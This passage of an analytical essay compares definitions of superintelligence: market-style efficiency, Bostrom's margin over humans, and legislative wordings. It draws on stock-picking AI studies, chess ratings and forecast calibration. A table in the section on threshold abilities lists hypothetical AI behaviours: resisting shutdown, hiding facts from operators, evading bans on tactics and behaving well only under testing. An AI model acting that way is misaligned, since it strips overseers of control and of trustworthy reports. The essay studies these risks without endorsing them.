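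Their model contains a safe asset and a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is a signal that traders can observe if they pay a cost c, and the rest is unpredictable. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price might mean that the informed traders have seen a good signal, but it might also mean that the supply of the asset happens to be low, so the price reveals the signal imperfectly. Traders switch between buying the signal and doing without it until both groups are equally well off. As long as some do each, the model's equations reduce to

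1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here ρ² is the share of the signal's variation that the price reveals, and the left side is the share that stays hidden. The letter a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. If these variances are equal, n is 1, and with ac at 0.05 about 10.5 percent of the signal's variation stays hidden. Halving the cost of research reduces that to about 5.1 percent. The formula does not include the amount of random variation in supply, because more of it makes research more profitable and attracts just enough informed traders to cancel its effect.

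Prices in Grossman and Stiglitz's model settle at what they call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Traders' profits from the remaining pricing errors pay for the research that keeps those errors small. Grossman and Stiglitz say they want to redefine market efficiency, not destroy it.

Only half of this argument applies to a machine. A market has to leave some profit for the people who correct it, or they will stop. A machine does not have to leave errors for anyone, because whoever runs it can pay for the computing in return for better answers. But computing still costs money, so a sensible system will stop refining an estimate when further accuracy is not worth the expense. An amateur astronomer who spends a year on one star might then find an error that the system could have found if it had spent more than a fraction of a second on the estimate.

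This makes efficiency difficult to use as a strict definition. A system might make foreseeable errors on thousands of unimportant questions because it spends its effort on more important ones. The definition could include a tolerance, as Jensen's does, and ignore errors that were not worth correcting. Arbital's figure of 10 percent is a somewhat similar tolerance for share prices. Cheaper computing should also shrink the remaining errors, just as cheaper research makes prices more informative in the model.

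### Why markets are no guide to strategy

A market price is an estimate, so it is a precedent only for the half of Yudkowsky's idea that concerns estimates. According to Arbital, asset markets have no equivalent of instrumental efficiency, because prices "do not directly select among strategic options". Arbital gives the example of designing a nuclear power station that runs on thorium dissolved in molten salt. Nobody knows how to spend $100 million to create a well-traded market that would design one so well that anyone who thought they had a better design should doubt their own judgement.

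The closest market equivalent to instrumental efficiency would be a pair of conditional markets. A company could let people trade on what its share price will be if it adopts plan A, and separately on what it will be if it adopts plan B, and then choose the plan with the higher price. This could help it decide between plans that somebody has already proposed, but traders would earn money by judging those plans, not by inventing a plan C. Instrumental efficiency also covers plans that were never put up for trading.

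Yudkowsky therefore needs a second precedent, and he uses chess. The supplement's discussion of prediction and steering gives the stock market as an example of prediction, within the narrow domain of short-term share prices, and Stockfish as an example of steering, within the narrow domain of chess. Neither precedent combines prediction with strategy or extends far beyond its own domain. One reader of Arbital suggested Google Maps as a broader example of an efficient strategist but soon withdrew it, reckoning that if the app seems to be sending you on a stupid route, there is about a 40 percent chance that it is.

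### Machines that beat the market

Recent studies suggest that AI systems can find pricing errors that professional investors missed. CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025) describes a working paper by Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh, *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on public stock market data, and retrained it each year using only the data available by then. Through 2020, its quarterly changes to the holdings of American mutual funds would have gained an average of $17.1 million per fund per quarter, compared with the $2.8 million by which the average fund beat its benchmark. It also outperformed 93 percent of managers over their careers.

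The paper reasons that if managers passed up $17.1 million, using the public information properly must have cost them at least that much. On this reading, prices could have been efficient in Jensen's sense for the managers of the time, while a program with lower costs could still do better. But the trades were hypothetical. Real purchases would have moved prices, and if rival funds had run the same program, they would have competed away much of the gain.

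Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, ran their test live to avoid hindsight. From April 2025 to January 2026, they had a leading American language model score every share in the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, from −5 to +5. The model searched the web on its own after the market closed and gave its scores before trading resumed. A portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, bought at the opening and replaced a day later, gained about 50 percent over the nine months, while the index gained about 26 percent. After adjustment for six factors known to affect returns, the portfolio's extra return was 0.184 percent a day. Trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that.

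The result is promising but rests on nine months in which the market rose strongly. If the true advantage were zero, chance would still produce an advantage or disadvantage this large about once in seventy tries. The portfolios also did well when Chen and Pu used the model's scores for longer periods, but the daily and monthly scores have a correlation of 0.91, so this adds little independent support. The joint test problem also applies, because the return counts as extra only if the six factors capture every relevant risk. An advantage of 0.184 percent a day is roughly 4 percent a month, which is below the 10 percent that people cannot predict, according to Arbital.

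The same system made errors that people could foresee. The shares it rated worst did about as well as the market, so anyone who knew its record could read "strong sell" as "no opinion". Chen and Pu suspect that companies and social media users obscure bad news more than good news. The scores also seem too high on average. The model was told to rate shares relative to all American shares in history, yet its average one-year score was 2.28. Chen and Pu link this optimism to the tendency of shares to rise over time, but comparing shares with one another should largely cancel out that tendency. The model could therefore beat the market with its best picks even though its readers could correct its errors.

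If a market is efficient relative to people but not to machines, an unaided investor should still distrust any idea for beating it. But the price may be much less accurate than the best estimate that public information allows. Efficiency relative to people is a standard set by human ability, and a random forest may already have exceeded it in a domain where people compete hard and are paid well for being right.

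Such a market would soon change, because machines that find errors also trade on them. Funds that described their methods as AI-driven held only about 1.2 to 1.4 percent of hedge fund assets in 2022 to 2024, up from between 0.3 and 0.6 percent in most of the preceding decade, according to NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*. As more money follows such systems, prices should come to reflect the information they use, and people will find those prices even harder to correct. Machines would then be partly responsible for the efficiency that makes the market a precedent.

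## The case for defining superintelligence by how far it exceeds humans

The random forest's lead over fund managers can be expressed in dollars. Defining superintelligence by how far it exceeds humans extends this kind of comparison from share trading to thinking in general.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of this kind, describing an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom, who quotes the passage in *Superintelligence*, suggests that Good may have been the first to explain these consequences.

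Bostrom's own definitions require slightly less. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. In *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), on the website Edge, he wrote of a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains". In the best-known version, from his 2014 book, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" humans in "virtually all domains of interest". A chapter later, he compares it with "the best current human minds" and requires only "many" domains, which he calls "very general". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks quoted this last version in a Gresham College lecture and noted that Bostrom concedes it is vague (Wilks, 2019).

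Because Bostrom's definition replaces "all" with "virtually all", AI design could be one of the few exceptions. Good's argument would then need a further premise, that the machine is better than humans at designing machines, which his own definition guarantees.

Bostrom deliberately leaves open whether a superintelligence runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He grants in the 2014 book that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but his main subject is what would lead to a superintelligence and what it would do.

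Bostrom changed his mind about groups, or at least his emphasis. In the 1997 paper, he denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Arbital also excludes companies, but its reason is that outsiders can see their mistakes. By 2014 Bostrom accepted that a group could qualify if it vastly outperformed any that exists today. He imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, about 700,000 would be alive there at once.

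### What the definition has in its favour

Systems can exceed humans by different amounts, so people can say that one system is further ahead than another, or that the best system is closer to superintelligence than last year's best. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and therefore see no need to say exactly where superintelligence begins. Efficiency does not allow this kind of ranking, because two systems are both efficient if people can foresee no errors in either, even if one is a thousand times more accurate.

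The margin definition also tolerates odd weaknesses. A system might be far ahead of people in 990 domains out of 1,000 and fail at a few strange ones, as the crossword program Dr. Fill failed at spelling backwards. Denying that such a system is superintelligent would seem perverse, and Bostrom's definition can include it because of the word "virtually". The requirement of efficiency in every domain, if read strictly, would exclude it after a single foreseeable error.

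Bostrom's definition allows weaknesses much more serious than bad spelling. In the 2014 book he describes an organisation that can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but neglects precautions against catastrophe and collapses after a short burst of growth. He would still call it a collective superintelligence if its abilities were great enough, because he doesn't want the term to require wisdom. Yudkowsky's definition would exclude this organisation if anyone outside it could see it was being reckless.

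A lead over humans is often easier to demonstrate than an absence of errors. If a chess program plays 100 games against the world champion and wins 90, the score is enough to show that the program is stronger. To show that it made no foreseeable errors, analysts would have to look for improvements to about 4,000 moves and find none. Somebody might still find one next year, but that would not change the score. This advantage disappears when there are no results to count. If a country adopts an industrial plan that takes thirty years to work, showing that the plan was much better than anyone else's is about as hard as showing that nobody could have improved it.

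### Forecasts, public statements and bills

Forecasters can use a margin definition even when it is vague. Müller and Bostrom asked AI experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and Bostrom reports that the full sample gave a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also forecasts superintelligence, and one of the project's forecasters gave a 60 percent chance of it arriving within three years of AI that can fully automate coding.

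Campaigners and companies use similar language. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be safe. Bloomberg reported the launch in October 2025 (*Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Two weeks later, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described his company's aims in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025).

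American legislators have also tried to define the term. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They had not yet released its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but their summary defines the term (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

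| Source | Lead over humans | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | "significantly outperform all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" |
| AI Futures Project | "much better than the best humans" | "virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| Suleyman | "far beyond" matching human performance | All tasks |
| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* | None: "match or exceed" | "most domains or tasks" |
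| Sanders and Casar | None: "match or exceed" | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |

All five compare a system's performance with that of people, but only the first three require the system to outperform them. The Future of Life Institute's wording comes from a paragraph of its statement that gives context about what AI companies say they want to build. The statement's demand uses "superintelligence" without defining it. Bloomberg changed "significantly" to "vastly", which suggests that people use these adverbs loosely.

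Under either bill, a system that only matches people could count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues would call a system at the level of a median person artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. Legislators have a good reason to leave out the margin, though. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years, and a court could hardly convict someone of building a system that "greatly" exceeds humans without deciding how large a margin that requires.

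But dropping the margin makes the definition much broader. Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough to be AGI. On a plain reading, such models might already match people across the "broad range" of tasks in the Sanders–Casar summary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is narrower because it says "most" and also requires other characteristics, such as operating autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments. The Sanders–Casar summary also covers any system that could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, however it compares with people at other tasks.

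These bills therefore support defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance, but they don't support the "greatly" in Bostrom's definition.

### How much is "greatly"?

Two people could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it greatly exceeds humans. Bostrom accepts this. His book describes one form of superintelligence as a mind like a human one but much faster. By "much" he means something like several orders of magnitude, and he leaves readers to interpret the rest sensibly. For another form, he suggests a system at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

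That is enough for clear cases, just as people can use the word "tall" without agreeing on a height. But a forecaster needs a more exact definition to tell whether a prediction came true.

Google DeepMind's answer is to make the opponent stronger. The system must beat the tens of thousands of experts whom Genewein and colleagues imagine working for ten years with the technology of 2010. They add that it should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 30,000 experts, that means beating 300,000 years of human work within a year. (They considered asking instead whether human help still improves the system, but decided against it.)

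A group's lead over its best member varies greatly between domains. A group of 30,000 experts would choose chess moves only slightly better than its best player would, but it would design a spacecraft far better than any one person could, because its members can divide up the work. A system that only just beats the group could therefore have a small lead over the best individual at chess and a very large one at engineering.

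Running the test is impractical because it would require hiring 30,000 experts for ten years, and they could not forget what they have learned since 2010. The closest substitute is to see whether AI can solve a problem that a research field has already failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Mathematicians had studied these equations for decades, although far fewer than 30,000 worked on this question. Such a proof is good evidence of superiority on one problem, but the definition requires superiority on virtually all tasks.

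The AI Futures Project uses the spread of human ability as its measuring stick. The gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. To calculate it, one first finds how rare a person's level of skill is, and then converts that into standard deviations above the median of a bell curve. If s is the result, the condition is

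s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × [s(best) − s(median)].

The median is at zero, so the system must be three times as far above it as the best person is. Suppose that trained people average 500 points on some exam, with a standard deviation of 100, and that the best of them is one in 10,000. This person is about 3.72 standard deviations above the median and scores 872. The system has to reach 11.16 standard deviations, or 1,616 points. On a bell curve, about one person in 3 × 10²⁸ would score that high. The project's method accordingly imagines drawing people from parallel Earths, since the real one would run out. (If the exam stops at 1,000 points, no system can pass, and domains with low ceilings are a problem for any margin definition.)

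The result depends heavily on the size of the pool from which the best person is drawn. If the best is one in a million rather than one in 10,000, the human score rises to 975 and the system's target rises by 310 points to 1,926, although the exam and the typical person are unchanged. The project partly addresses this by standardising the pool. Its "median professional" is the median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, had trained professionally for the task.

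The project also puts a number on "virtually all". Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, the system must be able to automate 95 percent of American remote jobs at the required level. This is the most exact of the margin definitions here, though the project warns that its model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

Chess shows how much the choice of median matters, even where everyone agrees on how to measure strength. The best human player has an Elo rating of about 2,840 and the best programs have about 3,700, although these ratings come from different pools of games and may not be strictly comparable. If the project's rule is applied directly to them, and the median professional is assumed to have a rating of 2,500, which a grandmaster must reach, then the best human is 340 points above the median. A superintelligence must exceed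 the best human by twice that gap, so it needs a rating of 3,520, and today's best programs qualify. If the median is instead an ordinary tournament player rated 1,500, a superintelligence needs 5,520, about 1,800 points more than the best programs have. The programs qualify only if the median is above 2,410.

Chess players also measure a lead by handicapping the stronger player, who starts without a pawn or a piece. The handicap that produces an even match shows the size of the lead. By convention, a knight is worth about three pawns, so a program that breaks even with a grandmaster when it starts without a knight is about three pawns ahead.

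Handicaps are still a useful measure of how far a program exceeds humans when ordinary results reveal little. With a rating gap of 860, the Elo formula predicts that the human will score 1 / (1 + 10^(860/400)) per game, or about 0.7 points in 100 games. A much stronger program could gain at most those 0.7 points, but it might be able to give up another pawn. The handicap a program can give also depends on the time limit. It is usually bigger in fast games, because people blunder more when they are short of time.

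### Comparing leads in different domains

A lead of three pawns in chess has no equivalent in weather forecasting. Suppose one system is three pawns ahead of humans at chess and has a Brier score 10 percent lower than theirs, while another is one pawn ahead and has a Brier score 30 percent lower. Nobody can say which system exceeds humans by more without deciding how to weigh a lead in pawns against a lower Brier score.

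Time is one unit that all domains share. According to Bostrom's book, a human mind running 10,000 times faster could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom also requires the fast mind to do everything a human mind can, which answers Wilks's objection that speed alone is not sufficient because calculators have long been fast and nobody considers them intelligent. The main limitation of using speed is that it doesn't measure how good the answers are.

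The AI Futures Project's standard deviations also apply to every domain, but they measure how rare a level of skill is, not how much someone with that skill can achieve. If all trained accountants are almost equally accurate, a tiny improvement on the accuracy of the best one could be many standard deviations. In a field where a few people do most of the valuable work, the same number of standard deviations could mean a huge difference in output.

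The online essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom never settles on a single meaning of intelligence, and that this fatally undermines his core argument. His definition of superintelligence is less vulnerable to this objection because it refers to cognitive performance. One can measure how well someone plays chess without a theory of what makes a good player, but a theory is needed to combine chess, forecasting and everything else into one number.

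Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a number in 2007. Their score for an agent π, which is any system that acts to earn rewards, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum covers every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward on that task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and each extra bit halves the task's weight.

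If we could calculate this score, "greatly exceeds" could mean scoring some fixed amount more than people do. But nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K for every task and there are infinitely many tasks to add up. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, say they don't use the score literally. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the top, a theoretical agent whose score real systems can approach but never reach.

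The weights would be a problem even if someone could compute them. A task that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Improving by 0.01 on the first task therefore adds 0.00125 to the score, while going from complete failure to perfection on the second adds only 0.00098. People who ask whether a machine greatly exceeds humans are usually thinking of hard tasks such as curing diseases, which would add very little to the score.

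Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the score to tasks of current or future human interest. This is close to Bostrom's "domains of interest". Someone would again have to choose the tasks and decide how much each matters.

However, Bostrom's definition often does not need such a total. It requires a system to be far ahead of humans in virtually all domains, and people can measure each domain on its own scale, using pawns for chess and Brier scores for forecasts. A system that is far ahead in every domain passes regardless of how the domains are weighted. Weights matter when the results are mixed, because someone must then decide which failures are acceptable under "virtually all". A system that cannot spell backwards should presumably still pass. A system that cannot design machines is a harder case, since it could not start Good's intelligence explosion, but a simple count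 of domains would treat the two failures alike.

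## The case that neither definition marks the point that matters

Which failures matter depends on why someone wants to know whether a system is superintelligent. A commenter on Arbital's entry about efficiency argued that efficiency is the wrong thing to ask about for most purposes. The commenter wrote that being efficient relative to people means roughly being "smarter in every way" than they are, but most discussions of AI concern systems that are smarter in only some ways. The safety problem and the economic value of AI do not change in kind when people lose their last advantage over it. Efficiency is therefore enough to produce many important effects, but almost none of them require it.

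Suppose an AI runs companies far better than any human executive but always underestimates construction times by 10 percent. Anyone who has seen its record can correct its schedules, so it is not efficient relative to people. Its owners would still become rich, and if it began to work against them, knowing about this bias would hardly help. Removing the bias might make the AI efficient, but it would barely change the AI's value or the danger it posed.

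Bostrom's definition has the same problem. An AI that greatly exceeds people in only half of all domains does not meet it, but could still be dangerous if those domains include persuasion, engineering and computer security.

The commenter also thought that assuming that an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. A comment below Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests why, noting that Yudkowsky often describes safety problems as hard precisely for systems that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour. An AI that misjudges people might do something its users hate while expecting them to approve. An AI without such errors would at least know that its users would object, although it might not care.

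### How much the reply defends

The reply to the first commenter defends efficiency as a plausible result of great cognitive power. It also claims that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it could not play superhuman chess. This conflicts with Arbital's scale, on which a chess program can win every game while still making mistakes that people notice. Even if the claim were right, it would show only that an important AI must be efficient at something, a much weaker requirement than being efficient at everything.

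The reply also concedes that the conclusion often doesn't require an assumption as strong as efficiency. For example, the paperclip maximizer could be very bad at forecasting elections and still think of the steel mill.

Yudkowsky similarly concedes that superintelligence is usually sufficient but rarely necessary to cause the problems studied in AI alignment. He expects many or most of them to appear in weaker systems first, and asks people to name the ability that causes each one. *Advanced agent properties* tries to name these abilities.

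| Problem | Ability that could produce it |
|---|---|
| The AI resists being switched off | Knowing that it has an off-switch, and planning backwards from its goals across many domains |
| It hides facts about itself from its operators | Modelling how other agents think |
| It gets round a ban on one tactic by finding a similar one | Increasingly powerful planning |
| It behaves well in tests and badly afterwards | Large gains in ability since the tests |
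| It gains a decisive material advantage | Enough engineering skill in one crucial field |

Arbital classes these abilities as absolute thresholds, which do not depend on how well people perform. An AI could reason worse than most adults and still understand that it has an off-switch and that being switched off would prevent it from reaching its goal. Both definitions of superintelligence compare a system with people, so neither specifies where such a threshold lies. Efficiency relative to all of humanity guarantees only that the AI has passed any threshold that a human would pass.

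### The dispute about corporations

The exchange began with Arbital's claim that corporations are not superintelligences because outsiders can see their mistakes. The commenter was willing to accept the conclusion but thought it had little to do with why people compare the two. In the commenter's view, people think about AI better when they picture an idealised corporation rather than an idealised human. Organisations can also pursue the wrong aims, and the commenter expected many solutions to that problem in AI to work for organisations too. The commenter considered the problem much more important in AI, but would have thought so even if corporations were efficient.

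Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a company the size of Microsoft could not have beaten the world champion at Go in 2010, because it could do little better than pick its strongest player. But Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* likewise limits corporations' advantage over individuals to work that divides into many human-sized pieces. Because corporations consist of people, they can also plan, understand their place in the world and try to deceive others. So they already have several of the abilities in the table without being efficient.

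Arbital then lists what would make a paperclip maximizer more dangerous than a corporation. It could think faster, improve its own basic algorithms and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It would also want to turn everyone into paperclips, while even a tobacco company has employees who would object to that. These are good reasons to think superintelligences would be more dangerous than corporations. But an AI could have all of these traits and still make errors that people can foresee, which supports the commenter's view that efficiency isn't what would make it more dangerous than a corporation.

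### Ability that does not lie on one line

Both sides of this exchange speak of systems as smarter or less smart. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can rank minds this way. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no principled way to sort them into types and weight them. A system might score 3.56 under one model, but it would score very differently under an equally plausible one.

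Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls a system a "savant" if it far exceeds people at some tasks and falls well below them at others. They expect AI to remain like this because it works so differently from a brain. They call this "strange intelligence" and expect it to show both brilliance and odd mistakes even within a single domain.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier puts it in the wrong category. Some critics concluded that these programs do not really learn what the objects are. If all ability could be ranked on a single scale, a program that confused a strawberry with a toy poodle would rank far below a child. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this to show that humans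 lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see. On this view, a glaring error shows little more than that the program has a blind spot.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a success. In people, a high IQ score may go along with other abilities. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that does not show that they can cope with a wide range of real situations.

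The lack of a single scale matters for Bostrom's definition only when results are mixed and someone has to decide which failures are compatible with "virtually all". Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect results to stay mixed, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines work differently from brains. They propose giving up the idea of a progression from narrow AI to general AI to superintelligence.

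Efficiency does not need a single scale of intelligence. If a listener can improve a system's rain forecasts, the forecasts contain a foreseeable error, regardless of how much rain forecasting contributes to intelligence. But the argument does weaken the inference from great ability to efficiency. Someone who spots an apparent blunder needs to know the system's record on problems of that kind, and should not dismiss their own judgement merely because the system is brilliant at other things. If strange intelligence is normal, people may never meet a system that is efficient in every domain, however powerful AI becomes.

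The strength of this argument depends on the prediction that human advantages will last, which has less evidence behind it than the claim that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a system could be ahead on all of them, just as one person can be taller, heavier and older than another. Developers can also train a system to overcome a weakness once they know about it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue from differences in design and the uneven abilities of animals. These give reason to expect some blind spots, but they don't show that any will be permanent or important.

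### Danger from a few abilities

If systems can be far ahead of humans in some domains and behind in others, the most dangerous one may not be superintelligent by either definition. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes this argument about threats to civilisation. Sotos accepts Bostrom's definition but thinks it focuses on the wrong thing. An intelligence that cannot communicate or move anything can do no harm, so the danger comes from what it is connected to, such as weapons, laboratories or an army. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he had a million people killed in two years through the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

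Sotos concludes that a malicious person with narrow but very capable software is a more immediate threat than a superintelligence, particularly in biotechnology. To compare the two, he imagines N independent actors who could each end civilisation, and who each have a probability P of doing so in any year. The time by which there is an even chance that one of them has done it is

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

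With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, this comes to 231 years, and one more actor with the same probability shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, it comes to 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of people, so Sotos suggests that the first superintelligence might matter no more than the 3,001st biologist.

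That comparison assumes that the superintelligence is no more dangerous than one person. Sotos also considers one with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, which is about as dangerous as 50,000 of his people. By his formula, adding it to the original 3,000 people cuts the 231 years to about 13, and it then accounts for about 94 percent of the risk. He responds that a world with 50,000 such people is both closer and more likely than software with the goal of killing everyone. His rough estimate of how many people have the knowledge is the 180,000 or so who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. With 180,000 such people, the figure is already 3.8 years, and adding the superintelligence lowers it only to about 3.

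The result therefore depends on the assumed figure of one in a million, which Sotos thinks is probably too low. But if the true figure were one in a billion, 180,000 people would give civilisation an even chance of lasting about 3,850 years, and the same superintelligence would reduce this to about 13 years. His arithmetic shows that superintelligence adds little risk if the world is already extremely dangerous, but it can't show that our world is that dangerous.

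Sotos's second argument does not depend on these numbers. A superintelligence must excel at biology, so software that excels at biology has to exist first. This is not quite a proof, because a system could excel in "virtually all" domains without excelling at biology, and both abilities might arrive in the same system at the same time. Still, someone who wants to limit the damage has good reason to secure laboratories and weapons before a superintelligence exists, since less capable software could also do harm. Sotos points out that snakes bite five million people a year despite having tiny brains. The same precautions might also delay a superintelligence, since even a brilliant plan may need supplies that take time to produce.

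Arbital agrees with part of this. An AI with enough skill in one decisive branch of engineering could be pivotal, whatever its performance elsewhere.

### Value from a few abilities

The commenter made the same claim about economic value, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give an argument for it in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They write that humans are specialists, adapted to the tasks that mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are worse, and an easily written program can beat him. Humans are still very useful, so AI does not have to be general to be very useful either. They add that a system concentrating its computing on a few tasks should usually do better at them than one spreading it over many.

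Even if that last claim is wrong and general systems outcompete specialized ones, a customer who needs a protein designed or a program rewritten pays for that one result, and the system's foreseeable errors in other domains do not lower the price.

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and can also do important things people can't. They say a useful definition must be feasible, consistent and assessable, and suggest measuring how fast a system learns new tasks rather than testing it on an endless list of existing skills. But somebody must still decide which tasks are important, as with Bostrom's "domains of interest".

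### Matching the threshold to the decision

The commenter allowed one exception, that efficiency is a fundamental threshold for "how hard it is for humans to do anything useful". Some decisions depend on this threshold. For example, a weather service deciding whether to keep paying forecasters to adjust a model's output needs to know whether they can still correct its errors. It can't settle this by knowing how far the model outperforms them or whether the model can also design aircraft.

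A system can become dangerous long before it meets either definition, so a definition could be clear and easy to test and still give the wrong answer for decisions about safety. An engineer deciding whether an AI should be able to reach its own off-switch needs to know whether the AI understands what the switch does and can plan around it. A regulator of laboratories needs to know what a narrow program lets an ill-intentioned user do. Arbital notes that people may need to have solved a safety problem by the time an AI first acquires the ability that causes it, so a law that applied only once an AI was superintelligent could come into force too late. The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids this with its separate clause on systems that could disempower humanity.

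## Can people test whether a system's estimates contain foreseeable errors?

A weather service can test whether its forecasters still improve on its model by asking them to write down a correction, applying it to a run of new forecasts, and comparing the average scores with and without it. If the corrected forecasts are reliably better, the model is not efficient relative to those forecasters, however accurate it is otherwise.

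No number of failed corrections can prove that a system's estimates contain no foreseeable errors. If forecasters try 50 corrections and none helps, somebody may still think of a 51st that does. Failures are stronger evidence when many capable people have tried hard and stood to gain from success, as in the stock market.

A correction must also keep working on new forecasts, because luck can make a useless one look good. Suppose all 50 corrections are useless, and the service uses a test that a useless correction passes one time in 20. On average, two or three would pass. Repeating the test on new forecasts would eliminate nearly all of those.

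### Correcting forecasts from their own record

The simplest test needs only the system's past forecasts and what happened. The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz described it in 1969. One fits a straight line to the record,

X = a + bA + error,

where A is the forecast and X the outcome. If the line has a = 0 and b = 1, no correction of this kind would have helped. Tom, who always guesses 3 ferry passengers too low, gives a = 3 and b = 1.

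The slope b can reveal errors that adding a constant would not fix. Suppose the ferry carries 200 passengers on an average day, with a standard deviation of 20, and Ines's misses of 10 are unrelated to how full it is. Her guesses then have a variance of 400 + 100 = 500, compared with 400 for the true numbers, and the slope is 400/500 = 0.8. If she guesses 230, her guess is probably too high, and a listener who knows the ferry's usual numbers will be more accurate on average by adjusting it to 200 + 0.8 × 30 = 224. Making this adjustment every day reduces the average squared miss from 100 to 80. Ines meets the looser condition on estimates because nobody can tell which way she will be wrong before she speaks, but she fails the stricter one, which lets people hear the estimate first.

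Ines's guesses are too extreme, but language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50 percent. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system that Bridgewater, a hedge fund, built from language models. They found that the models hedge. For example, a model may answer 60 percent when the right probability is 85. To correct this, they convert each probability p to its log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), multiply by √3, and convert back. A forecast of 70 percent becomes 81 percent, and 30 percent becomes 19.

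On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, this correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the multiplier from an earlier paper, so they had not tuned it to these questions. When they instead fitted a multiplier to a different set of questions, the score improved by a little over half as much. The error was therefore foreseeable, and someone who knew nothing about the events could have removed most of it. A multiplier of 2.27 would have done slightly better than the one from the earlier paper, but they could identify it only in hindsight.

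Rescaling also improved the Brier scores of the bots that entered tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, in the first half of 2025. Scores improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The evidence on newer bots is less clear. When Metaculus asked bot makers for advice after its spring 2026 tournament, they disagreed about whether such corrections help. Rescaling may worsen forecasts that a bot's maker has already rescaled.

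One error with a known direction seems to have persisted into 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. That surprise alone is weak evidence of a foreseeable error, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen. The yearly underestimates are stronger evidence, because anyone who knew the record could have raised the forecast. Alexander adds that some experts do not think there is a problem.

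### Adding human forecasts

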